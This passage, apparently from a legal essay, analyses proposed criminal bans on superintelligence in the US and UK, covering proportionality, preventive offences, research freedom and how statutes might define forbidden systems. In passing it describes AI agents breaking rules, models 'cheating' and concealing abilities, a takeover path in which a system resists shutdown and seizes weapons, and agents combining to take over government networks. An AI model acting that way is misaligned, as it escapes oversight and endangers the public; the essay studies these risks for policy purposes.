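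The Trump administration, by contrast, wants fewer regulatory barriers, and its Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models. The Associated Press said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and both versions were still in committee in November.

Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the original sponsors in the House, wants the party to put the ban, the pause and regulation at the top of its agenda from the first day. But bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to start again. A Democratic majority could give the bill hearings and perhaps a vote, but it could not easily make it law, because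 that would require either President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

Casar may try a narrower bill first. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of the use of AI in research. The next day Casar posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs even better AI. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against it and thought that some Republicans might agree. Asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill. That bill offers little guidance because, as Schlangen notes, it mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it.

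A milder American proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, has support from both parties. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, put it forward in July, days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order the top companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous. Companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to comply. The bill resembles Liu Renwen's security measure and has the same weakness, since both depend on the switch still working when someone needs it.

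### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The British bill came out of a longer campaign by ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligence. In 2025 the group collected politicians' support for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, a more modest demand than a criminal ban. It passed 100 supporters in December, California Insider reported. They included Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary. By July 2026 there were over 125, according to Sobel, who was one of them.

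Sobel and ControlAI had earlier tried to amend another bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* would have defined superintelligence in law as AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains that the campaigners then wrote a whole bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Sobel presented it to the House of Commons on 8 September.

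ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* may differ in places from the text before Parliament, but the definition of the forbidden system is the same in both except for one plural. It covers an AI system that can seriously damage the United Kingdom's security because it can subvert, get round or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

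This gives the British offence a clearer protected interest than Magata's, because the law has protected national security for centuries. Sobel also appealed to national security in a speech reported by Pinsent Masons, calling a superintelligence on British soil a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and arguing that a sovereign country could not allow one.

#### Crimes and ministerial powers

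The draft creates criminal offences and also gives ministers wide powers, with further offences for people who defy them.

| Conduct | What the prosecutor must show | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developing a superintelligence, or facilitating its development | Intention, or reckless disregard of the risk | Life imprisonment; for companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
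| Deploying or operating one | Intention | The same |
| Working on an "accelerant", such as automated AI research | Intention | The same |
| Ignoring official precautions when developing AI | No reasonable excuse | A fine that ministers would set |
| Concealing information | Intention to conceal | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Obstructing inspectors or disobeying orders | Intention, or no reasonable excuse | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |

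A company that continued to commit one of the most serious offences could face a further daily fine of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. After a conviction for developing or running a superintelligence, the court would have to confiscate the models, data, code and hardware involved, and normally order their destruction. When sentencing, judges would consider how senior the offender was, what they did to reduce the risk and whether they cooperated.

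The first offence is broad mainly because it covers "facilitating", which includes work designed to improve an AI system materially in a "precursor skill". The draft names four such skills: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. The system must be able to do these things without meaningful human direction. Earning revenue to buy services or other resources counts as acquiring money. A firm that deliberately trained an agent to run a profitable online shop by itself might therefore be committing a crime that carries a life sentence, which most supporters surely do not intend.

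The draft also covers well-meaning researchers who escape the existing law. Someone who intentionally works towards a superintelligence could not argue in defence that the work was meant to bring benefits, followed a voluntary safety code, or was a by-product of other research. Magata would let a laboratory continue if its safety system were good enough, but ControlAI would not. In judging recklessness, the court would give no credit for precautions meant to manage a superintelligence instead of preventing one.

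Lesser controls would apply to computing power, training data and training methods. Ministers would have to list computing power as a "precursor resource", and large suppliers would then have to keep a register of their customers, the amounts supplied and, where known, the purpose. Every supplier would have to report any suspicion that a customer was using its computers to commit an offence. Developers would have to filter their training data and avoid rewarding dangerous skills during training. Before making these rules, the Home Secretary would have to publish the evidence that they would work and restrict no more than necessary. The Home Secretary would then have to review that assessment at least every six months.

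Inspectors could enter business premises, test a company's AI and forbid the company to record the test. The Home Secretary could suspend an activity if they reasonably believed that someone had broken the law or was likely to. In an emergency, the Home Secretary could give orders lasting up to six months at a time, even to a company that had broken no rule. These powers partly address the worry about timing, because officials could act before a trial or even an offence.

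Ministers would also have to make rules for two schemes, one to protect whistle-blowers and one to encourage developers to report accidental breaches without fear of being charged. Magata feared that a ban would drive research underground. A company that finds a forbidden skill in a model it has trained will not report it if doing so could lead to a life sentence, so the offence probably needs a scheme of this kind.

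The bill's drafting is unfinished. The clause that sets the fine for ignoring precautions refers to an offence in clause 13(7), but the offence is in clause 13(9). Clause 13(7) contains the minister's duty to review the evidence. A parliamentary committee could correct this in minutes, but the mistake matters more in a criminal statute than in a policy paper because a court may refuse to guess which penalty Parliament intended.

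#### The duty to seek an international ban

The offences would apply only to activities in the United Kingdom, though a person who directed such work from abroad could also be guilty. A company that did all its work abroad would commit no crime under the bill, even though a system that could defeat the British army would be just as dangerous if it were built in California. To address this, ControlAI would require the government to seek a worldwide prohibition, with inspections and measures to bring in countries that stay out.

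The government would have to convene or co-host a ministerial meeting at least every six months. It would also have to prepare plans in case a superintelligence appears at home or abroad, and test them in an exercise every six months. Parliament cannot order other governments to agree, so ministers might negotiate as required and achieve nothing. The campaigners present the domestic ban as a first step, and according to Pinsent Masons, ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

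### The British government's refusal

Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, which means a backbencher put it forward, not the government. Such bills rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and depend in practice on the government's goodwill. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that, on the day Sobel presented the bill, ministers declined to support it but were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security.

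A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking the government to back the ban. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). It also rejected the idea of a kill switch (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*).

Others in Parliament called for action on AI without endorsing the offences Sobel proposed. Darren Jones, also a Labour MP, wrote an open letter urging the United Nations to intervene against unsafe development of superintelligence. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill, but its concern was threats to human rights generally.

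The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for Friday 13 November 2026. It is unclear whether MPs reached the bill that day. Even if they debated it, the bill was unlikely to progress much further without government support.

Burnham's language has nonetheless moved closer to Sobel's. Around the beginning of December, the prime minister told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could build itself without human control. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact's four guardrails are that people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, that developers report risks and incidents, that independent experts can check their work, and that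 AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham and Sobel now agree about much of the danger and about the need for an international agreement. They differ on whether Britain should first make developing strong AI a crime at home. The prime minister's plan asks companies to be transparent and offers them help from the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. Sobel's bill would require the same companies to admit inspectors, and their directors could go to prison for life.

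## Whether a possible catastrophe justifies punishing research

Burnham and Sobel largely agree about the danger, but that does not settle whether the state may imprison researchers because of it. The answer depends on what good the offence would protect and whether punishment is a proportionate way to protect it.

### The autonomous existence of humankind

Magata describes the protected interest, the "autonomous existence of humankind", as the preservation of the present state, in which human beings exist autonomously. A superintelligence could end that state by destroying or enslaving humankind.

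Homicide law covers part of this, since destroying humankind would mean killing everyone. But it protects living people as individuals, not the generations who would never be born. It also does not cover enslavement. If a superintelligence made every important decision, people could be healthy and well fed and still have lost what Magata wants to protect. Public-safety offences such as arson leave the same gap, because they protect people's bodies and property but not their power to run their own affairs.

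Magata calls the interest highly unusual and suggests that it may need its own theory of criminal law, but existing crimes protect similar interests. The crime of genocide protects the existence of national, ethnic, racial and religious groups as well as the lives of their members, and treason laws protect a country's power to govern itself. If the law may protect the survival and self-government of one people, it is hard to see why it may not protect everyone's. However, these crimes generally require a hostile purpose, so they support Magata's choice of interest but not the punishment of researchers who mean well.

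It is more doubtful that the interest is definite enough. Destruction is a clear idea, but autonomy is a matter of degree. A bank that lets software decide who gets a loan has given up a little of it. A long series of such decisions might leave people with no real say, even if voters had approved every one. The status quo is also an awkward standard, because many people now live under dictators and have little autonomy.

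This vagueness need not make the offence vague, because the prosecutor in an abstract endangerment case would not have to prove that humankind's autonomy was in danger. But judges use the protected interest to interpret a statute and to decide whether its penalties are excessive, and such a broad interest could justify almost any prohibition. A legislature could narrow the interest to the lives of very large numbers of people and the ability of human institutions to overrule or shut down the systems they use. That would exclude reversible dependence on software.

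### From research to disaster

Magata would apply the three usual tests of proportionality, which ask whether punishment is suitable, whether it is necessary, and whether its benefits outweigh its burdens. Magata expects suitability to be the hardest to establish, because lawmakers would have to confirm "with considerable certainty" that the conduct is harmful. German constitutional lawyers usually require only that a suitable measure can further its aim, and they consider doubts about the size of the danger when they weigh benefits against burdens. On either approach, somebody has to explain how a particular kind of research would lead to the harm.

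Castel and Castel, in *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence*, an article on international law that Magata cites, described a path in 2016 much like the one in Magata's forecast. Together the two accounts come down to five steps:

1. Researchers build a human-level system.
2. It improves itself rapidly by rewriting its own software.
3. Its aims conflict with those of people, and it resists attempts to switch it off.
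4. Its makers do not notice in time.
5. It gains enough power, for example by hacking and by taking over weapons, to defeat any human response.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. METR's November estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research, but people who doubt that progress would accelerate out of control expect shortages of chips, electricity and time for experiments to slow it down. The OpenAI breach shows that developers can fail to notice what their systems are doing.

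There is less evidence that a system would have hostile aims or could defeat every human response. The OpenAI agents' rule-breaking does not show that they had lasting aims of their own, and hacking a website takes far less capability than defeating an army. Still, a system could do enormous damage while pursuing an aim its makers gave it.

The chance of the disaster is the product of the chances of its five steps, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have happened. If each step has a 1 in 2 chance, the disaster has a 1 in 32 chance, but if each has a 1 in 10 chance, that falls to 1 in 100,000. Moderate disagreements about each step can therefore change the total more than 3,000-fold, which helps explain why well-informed people disagree so much about it.

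Setting out the steps also helps a legislature decide which research to forbid. Automating AI research contributes directly to rapid self-improvement, and training agents to hack contributes to the power they might misuse. Predicting protein shapes contributes little to either. Research on detecting concealment should make a disaster less likely, but a ban on all AGI research would stop it. A narrow offence is therefore easier to defend as suitable than a broad one. Even a narrow offence would raise hard cases, because researchers testing whether a model can escape may have to let it try.

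### The arithmetic of extreme harm

Many supporters of a ban think that uncertainty about the chain of events matters little because so many lives are at stake. They multiply the number of people who would die by the probability that they will, which gives the expected deaths. For 8 billion people, a 1 in 1,000 chance gives 8 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance gives 8,000. The directors of a company that sold a product certain to kill 8,000 people could expect to go to prison, and by this reasoning a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is just as bad. Counting future generations would make the figure far larger.

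American judges sometimes use a similar formula to decide whether someone was negligent. Under the formula, which comes from two cases about tugboats, a person should take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) applies this to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Two physicists had found no risk "of any significance whatsoever". If that means a probability of zero, the expected loss is zero. If it means one in a trillion, and the loss of the Earth counts as infinite, the expected loss is infinite. The result depends on which number is assigned to the physicists' words, even though the evidence is the same.

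Putting a finite price on humankind does not solve the problem. The American judge Richard Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion, or about $500 trillion after discounting for time, and applied the figure to an older accelerator on Long Island. He assumed a one-in-ten-million chance of disaster each year for ten years, which comes to an expected loss of $500 million. The research was worth $2.1 billion and cost $1.7 billion, so the project had an expected net loss of $100 million and looked like a mistake.

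Johnson then changed two of Posner's guesses. Valuing a life at $35,000 instead of $50,000, and the research at $350 million a year instead of $250 million, turned the accelerator's loss into a gain of $1.1 billion. But Johnson pointed out that economists who study dangerous jobs usually value a life at about $5 million, which would make the loss far larger than Posner's estimate. With inputs this uncertain, the calculation can support either answer.

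Critics add that such reasoning would justify punishing almost anything, since even a 1 in 8 billion chance of killing everyone amounts to one expected death. People can imagine ways that a virus laboratory or a radio message to distant stars might lead to human extinction, and nobody can prove that the chance is below one in a million. The same arithmetic can also count against a ban. If AI research has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a plague that would otherwise kill everyone, banning it would result in 8,000 expected deaths. Supporters cannot answer this by pointing to the size of the stakes, because human extinction is at stake either way.

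### A minimum standard of evidence

A better answer is to require some evidence of the harm before its size counts. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court did this in a case about the same collider (BVerfG 2010). A German woman living in Zurich feared that the Earth might have less than five years left. She wanted Germany, a member of the organisation that runs the collider, to press for a limit on its energy, at least until somebody had disproved the danger empirically.

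The court held that the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and that science must be able to rule out an apocalyptic outcome for all practical purposes. But it refused to take up the complaint. The complainant, in the English wording of the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

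According to the BVerfG, someone who gives such a warning must describe an independently checkable link between the research and the harm. They must also address the evidence against it at a competent scientific level, and cannot rely on a general distrust of science or just demand that the state prove them wrong. These requirements apply however large the feared harm is. The court reasoned that people could otherwise stop any research by inventing a warning to fit it.

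Warnings about AI meet this standard much better than the warning about black holes. Even the few scientists who thought a collider disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. Some people who warn about AI build it themselves, and other people can check parts of their account by testing whether models conceal their abilities, evade restrictions or speed up AI research. The final step, in which a system defeats every human response, is harder to check because nobody could safely run the experiment.

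The court contrasted the collider with nuclear power, where everyone agreed that deadly radioactivity existed and argued only about whether engineers could contain it. AI now seems to fall between the two, because some dangerous abilities clearly exist but people still dispute whether humans could permanently lose control of a system that has them.

The ruling is a limited guide to criminal law. It concerned what the state must do to protect a citizen, and the judges left it mostly to the government and parliament to weigh scientific disputes. A parliament may therefore be free to restrict research even when the evidence is too weak to oblige it to do so. But a prison sentence is much more serious than asking a laboratory to use less energy, which is a reason to demand more evidence.

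Johnson suggests that a court could also assess such warnings by examining how the experts could have gone wrong, looking for weak theory, faulty work, credulity, neglect and bias. Johnson gives little weight to a consensus of particle physicists about the collider because their careers depended on the collider. AI researchers have a similar interest in continuing their work, and campaigners may have an interest in raising the alarm, so a court should be slow to settle the matter by counting experts on either side.

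Supporters can also answer the objection about benefits by estimating how much the offence itself would change the risk. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, which amounts to 8 million expected deaths. If the offence reduced that chance by a tenth, it would prevent 800,000 expected deaths. If it instead drove research to less careful laboratories and raised the chance by a tenth, it would add 800,000. This method is fairer than counting all 8 million deaths in favour of the ban, but a small mistake about the law's effects can reverse the conclusion.

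Finally, many supporters do not think the probability is tiny. Someone who puts it at one in ten does not need an unusual theory of risk to justify strict laws. The objection about far-fetched dangers hardly applies to their case, which depends on whether the evidence supports that estimate.

### Necessity, balance and Magata's exception

The necessity test requires a legislature to choose the mildest of equally effective measures, so the result depends largely on how well licences and fines would work. Suppose a disaster would kill all eight billion people, and licensing would leave the chance of it one in a million higher than prison sentences would. Prison would then save 8,000 more lives in expectation, so licensing would fail the test. But nobody could detect such a small difference, and a legislature that relied on it could call any punishment necessary. The comparison should therefore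 include only differences supported by evidence.

The balance test weighs the reduction in risk against the burden on the people punished and the benefits that everyone else loses. Magata acknowledges some of these benefits, including fewer road accidents and better medicine. Another question is how much risk to attribute to one person. If 10,000 people worked on a project with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone, an equal share would be 800 expected deaths each, which makes even a long sentence look lenient. But a junior engineer whom the company could replace the next day changes the risk very little. Heavy sentences are easier to justify for the people who decide to go ahead with the project.

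Magata also asks whether legislators must follow the principle of proportionality when the possible harm is immeasurable. The article does not answer this, but Magata's next question, whether it would be right to neglect conduct that could cause such harm, suggests some sympathy for an exception. The best argument for an exception is that legislatures can usually correct their mistakes, but nobody could correct one that led to human extinction. However, proportionality also requires legislators to examine whether a danger is real and whether punishment would reduce it. If they could skip these questions whenever the feared harm was large enough, advocates of a criminal ban could get by with less evidence by predicting a worse catastrophe.

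The exception also seems unnecessary, because the German court's approach already lowers the required probability as the possible harm grows, while still requiring a coherent account of how the harm would happen. Magata's own conclusion also calls for a calm assessment of how realistic the harm is.

### Limits on preventive offences

Legislatures already punish some conduct long before it causes harm. Ashworth, in *A New Generation of Omissions Offences?*, describes British crimes that apply even earlier than attempt, conspiracy and incitement. Under the Terrorism Act 2006, for example, it is a crime to do anything in preparation for an act of terrorism that one intends to commit. According to Lee, in *Criminalising Pre-Inchoate Terrorism-Related Offences*, a later law makes it possible to be guilty for viewing, just once, material likely to be useful to a terrorist. The criminologist Lucia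 Zedner calls this way of thinking "pre-crime" because, in a phrase quoted in the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*, it concerns "that which has not yet occurred and may never do so". A catastrophe caused by strong AI also has not yet occurred and may never occur.

Ashworth and Zedner wrote the standard work on the subject, *Preventive Justice* (2014). Carvalho (2015) explains in *Review of Preventive Justice* that they regard prevention as an old and legitimate function of the state. But they argue that the state's duty to protect people comes with a duty of justice to respect each individual's rights, and they worry that the state usually puts protection first when the two conflict. Zedner and Ashworth (2019) warn in *The rise and restraint of the preventive state* that increasingly coercive preventive laws threaten civil liberties.

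Lee lists nine possible constraints on offences that apply long before any harm occurs. A strong-AI offence would have particular difficulty meeting two of them, remoteness and culpability. It is remote because many other people's decisions, and perhaps the system's own behaviour, come between an engineer's work and any disaster. As for culpability, a person who prepares an act of terrorism intends to commit one, but Ashworth points out that prosecutors need not prove any such intention for many possession offences. An offence of developing strong AI would be more like those possession offences.

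Some supporters of criminalization compare strong AI with terrorism. In *The Scope of Serious Crime and Preventive Justice*, Sorell defends even highly intrusive preventive measures, including criminalizing preparation, against terrorism in the form of mass killing, but not against a much wider range of crimes. A strong-AI catastrophe would certainly be serious enough to justify such measures. But researchers, unlike terrorists, do not want people to die, so the comparison justifies early action better than it justifies the same sentence.

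Magata's omission offence faces a further obstacle, because lawyers traditionally want a special reason to punish people for failing to act. Ashworth accepts two such reasons. Either someone else's vital interests are at stake and the duty is not too demanding, or the person has chosen a role or trade that carries special duties. AGI developers have chosen their trade, and other people's lives may depend on how they practise it. But the duty would be too demanding if nobody yet knew how to build the required safety system.

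*Democratic limits to preventive criminal law* argues that crimes of preparation and possession undermine self-government, because citizens must be politically independent of the government if it is to represent them. This objection has less force against a law aimed at a few companies with enormous data centres. It would gain force if strong AI became cheap enough to run at home, because the police would then have a reason to search ordinary people's computers.

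Carvalho argues that Ashworth and Zedner judge prevention by the principles of ordinary punishment without asking whether those principles are part of the problem. This criticism could help defenders of the offence. If criminal law has always been partly preventive, as Ashworth and Zedner's own history shows, then an early offence is consistent with it, although that history does not make any particular preventive offence fair.

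### Freedom of research and computer code

Constitutions also limit what a legislature may do to researchers, and Germany's gives them unusually strong protection. Article 5(3) of the Basic Law guarantees freedom of research without listing exceptions, so parliament can restrict it only to protect something else the constitution protects. That includes human life, and human dignity would probably cover enslavement. A German version of the offence would therefore do better to rely on life and dignity than on Magata's new interest. In the collider case, the BVerfG warned that the duty to analyse risks must not become so strict that it stifles research. It added that everyone has to live with the risks that remain beyond present knowledge.

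The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights also says that scientific research shall be free of constraint. It allows limits that are set by law, respect the essence of the right and are proportionate, but it binds member states only when they implement EU law. The European Convention on Human Rights, which also covers Britain, has no separate clause on research, so researchers have to rely mainly on the right to freedom of expression in Article 10. A state may restrict that right when necessary for national security or public safety. A ban on a dangerous training run would be easier to defend under Article 10 than a ban on publishing the theory behind it.

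Article 47 of China's constitution protects the freedom to engage in scientific research, but Article 51 says citizens may not use their freedoms to harm the interests of the state or society. Chinese courts also cannot strike down a statute for breaching the constitution. If the legislature made developing strong AI a crime, a researcher would have little chance of overturning the law in court.

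The US Constitution does not mention research, so the main protection for it is the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. But the risk of extreme harm has persuaded a court to restrict speech at least once. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, partly on the grounds that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear annihilation. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

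Computer code is a harder case because it both expresses ideas and makes machines do things. American appeal courts addressed this in three cases:

- In *Bernstein* (1999), a mathematician challenged rules that required a licence to publish encryption code. The judges held that the code was protected speech and the licensing rules were unconstitutional, but the court withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never took place.
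- In *Junger* (2000), a law professor challenged similar rules. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that the government may have good reasons to regulate what the code does.
- In *Corley* (2001), film studios sued over a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting the program online, because the law was aimed at what the program did and not at any idea it expressed.

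Under the approach in *Junger* and *Corley*, the government must show that it has a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and that it does not restrict much more speech than necessary. A ban on training a strong AI would probably survive this test, since running thousands of chips for months is mostly conduct. The outcome is less certain for the finished model, which consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the system does. People cannot read weights for ideas as a programmer reads source code, so weights are easier to regulate than ordinary software. A researcher charged with facilitating strong AI by publishing a paper on how to build it would have a much better defence, because the paper has no effect until somebody reads it.

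## How a statute could define the forbidden system

Even where a constitution allows a ban on training strong AI, legislators still have to define which systems it covers. They could base the definition on whether a system can direct itself, how capable it is compared with people, how much damage it could do, whether it combines several dangerous traits, or how much computing power its developers used to train it. Prosecutors would have to prove different facts under each definition.

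### What the prosecutor would have to prove

**Independent control ability.** The prosecutor would have to prove that a system has a lasting capacity to direct its own behaviour outside its makers' control. One bad output would not be enough, and the prosecutor would also have to rule out an ordinary malfunction. The best evidence would be a system that repeatedly broke a rule its makers had given it. Britain's AI Security Institute calls this behaviour "cheating", and its research suggests that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect (Mondaq, 2026). Evidence might therefore be hardest to find in cases involving the most dangerous systems.

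ControlAI's draft bill uses almost the same idea of behaviour outside the program to define AI in general. It describes AI as a system that can adapt "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers", which includes spam filters. A submission on another British bill, published by the UK Parliament, adds that the system must be able to operate or adapt "without ongoing human guidance", but spam filters can do that too.

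ControlAI's draft has a better test for its precursor skills, which is whether a system can use them without meaningful human direction. Direction is not meaningful if the human role is "nominal or perfunctory", or if people only supply access or carry out the system's instructions. A court can hear witnesses on what the people did, which is much easier than deciding how independent a machine is.

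**Performance compared with humans.** Under Sanders and Casar's later definition, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, an AI must exceed "human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". To prove this, a prosecutor would need a list of domains, a human standard for each, and results showing that the system beats the standard in more than half of the domains.

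The definition covers systems that exceed humans in "most" domains, but it contains no list of domains and no standard of human performance. Anthony Aguirre makes the same objection to the phrase "human-level AI" in *Keep the Future Human*, asking which humans it refers to and at which capabilities. The list causes as much trouble as the standard, because the result depends on how the domains are divided. Suppose a court uses ten domains, six of them sciences, and the system beats people only in the sciences. The system exceeds humans in six domains out of ten, which is "most". If the defence persuades the court to treat science as a single domain, the same system exceeds humans in one out of five.

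The words "across most domains" are still worth including. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) shortens the definition to a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", which, read literally, would cover a pocket calculator.

Sobel's bill defines the forbidden system by its power to cause an outcome, rather than by comparison with people. The prosecutor would have to prove that the system can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities that the bill names, such as the army and police, and so seriously damage national security. Sanders and Casar include a similar test as an alternative, which is whether the system can destroy or disempower humanity.

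This definition is the closest of the five to the harm that people fear, but whether a system meets it depends on things outside the system. A model that can't defeat anyone from a sealed computer might be able to with internet access and a budget, and the definition does not specify which situation a court should consider. If the police improved their own computers, a forbidden system could become lawful without anybody changing it.

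The definition also omits the autonomy requirement in ControlAI's earlier kill-switch amendment. A hacking tool might therefore qualify if it was powerful enough, even if it worked only when a spy operated it. A British defence system might also qualify, because the ban binds the Crown and an AI built to defeat an enemy's army could perhaps defeat Britain's.

Under Aguirre's definition of AGI, the prosecutor would have to prove that a system matched or exceeded the most capable humans in autonomy, generality and intelligence. The defence would need to rebut only one of the three. This would protect makers of specialised tools and of general tools that stay under supervision. However, a statute would still need a threshold for each property, and "top human capability" again raises the question of which humans and which tasks to use for comparison.

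The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 American bill introduced by the Republican senator Josh Hawley, uses a similar combination. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, officials would assess systems for three features: operating autonomously for long periods, matching or exceeding human cognition across most domains, and potentially modifying themselves to get round human control. "For long periods" is better than "highly autonomous" because a court can at least measure time.

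A statute could define the forbidden system by the computing power used to train it. The prosecutor would then have to prove how many arithmetic operations the training took. For a language model, engineers estimate this by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips that each manage 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁵.

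The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and includes later fine-tuning in the count. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10²⁶ as the threshold for reporting to the federal government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

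Crossing one of these thresholds triggers safety and reporting duties but is not a crime. The bills before Congress also use computing power to regulate systems rather than to define superintelligence. The House version of the Sanders and Casar bill would pause work on systems at 10²⁵ operations, while Hawley's bill defines an "advanced" system as one above 10²⁶, according to Congress Docket. The 400-billion-weight model would fall under the European rule and the House bill but not under California's law or Hawley's bill.

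Computing power is a poor measure of danger because methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years and fall below the European threshold in the fourth. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or give a finished model more time to work on each problem. Aguirre proposes capping the computing power used to run systems as well as to train them, which would partly address this.

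| Definition | What it measures | What it covers by mistake | What escapes | Can a developer know before training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent control ability | Capacity to act outside the makers' instructions | Ordinary learning software, on a literal reading | A system whose makers permit everything | No |
| Performance compared with humans | Results in many fields against a human standard | A very able assistant that never acts alone | A system that is dangerous in only two or three fields | Roughly, from the results of smaller models |
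| Power to cause an outcome | Ability to defeat named authorities | Defence systems and powerful tools under human direction | A system that could kill many people without defeating the state | No, and perhaps not afterwards |
| Autonomy, generality and intelligence | Three properties, all at a high level | A capable general agent that is in fact safe | A system that falls just short on one property | Partly, since the makers choose some of its autonomy |
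| Training computing power | Number of arithmetic operations | Large models with harmless uses | Efficient models and groups of small ones | Yes, quite accurately |

### Three invented systems

Three hypothetical cases show the differences. The first is a protein model, trained with 10²⁴ operations, that designs proteins far better than any biologist and does nothing else. The second is a general assistant, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, that outperforms leading experts in most fields but waits for a person to approve each step. The third involves twelve agents from twelve companies, each trained with 10²⁴ operations and no more capable than a junior employee. One finds flaws in software, one writes persuasive messages and one moves money. When somebody connects all twelve, they can take over government and police networks.

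| Definition | Protein model | Assistant | Twelve agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent control ability | Lawful | Lawful while the approval is real | Forbidden, if the group acts outside its instructions |
| Performance compared with humans | Lawful | Forbidden | Lawful |
| Power to cause an outcome | Lawful | Possibly forbidden | Forbidden, if the group is one system |
| Autonomy, generality and intelligence | Lawful | Lawful | Probably lawful |
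| Training computing power, at 10²⁵ | Lawful | Forbidden | Forbidden only if a court adds the agents together |

The protein model is lawful under all five definitions, which seems right. But the American bill also bans systems with a precursor characteristic, such as the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A model that designs medicines extremely well might also help someone design a toxin. ControlAI's draft is more lenient here, because it counts a weapons skill only if the system can work independently, and the protein model needs a biologist to direct it.

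Roll Call mentions two more characteristics, the capacity to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. A poker program deceives people whenever it bluffs. So a statute that defines superintelligence carefully can still cover programs like this if its list of precursors is too loose.

The assistant meets some of the definitions and not others because it is capable but needs a person's approval to act. How much protection that approval offers depends on the person giving it. Someone who approves 400 steps an hour spends nine seconds on each and probably controls very little. Under ControlAI's test for precursor skills, a court could dismiss such approval as perfunctory. The draft is weaker on automated AI research, where a system acts with "material autonomy" only if nobody specified or approved its objectives, designs or methods before each material stage. That clause does not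 expressly exclude perfunctory approval, so a laboratory could try to stay within the law by paying someone to approve each stage without reviewing it.

The agents are the hardest case. None of the twelve companies has built anything remarkable, and each agent used only a tenth of the computing power needed to reach the threshold. Together they used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold, but a court could add the figures up only if the statute allowed it. Sobel's definition fits the danger best, provided that twelve connected programs count as "an AI system", which the definition leaves unclear. A drafter could add "including systems operating together". The forbidden system would then come into existence when somebody connected the agents, possibly without the original makers' knowledge.

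No single measure handles all three cases well. A sensible compromise would be to forbid a system only if it exceeds a computing threshold and also has high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Small developers could then be sure that the offence did not apply to them, and large ones would know before training that they had to check the other conditions. The compromise would miss the twelve agents, so a legislature worried about them would need a separate offence of assembling a system to attack the authorities. Missing some dangerous systems is a serious drawback, but it seems better than threatening the makers of every modest agent with prison.

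### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

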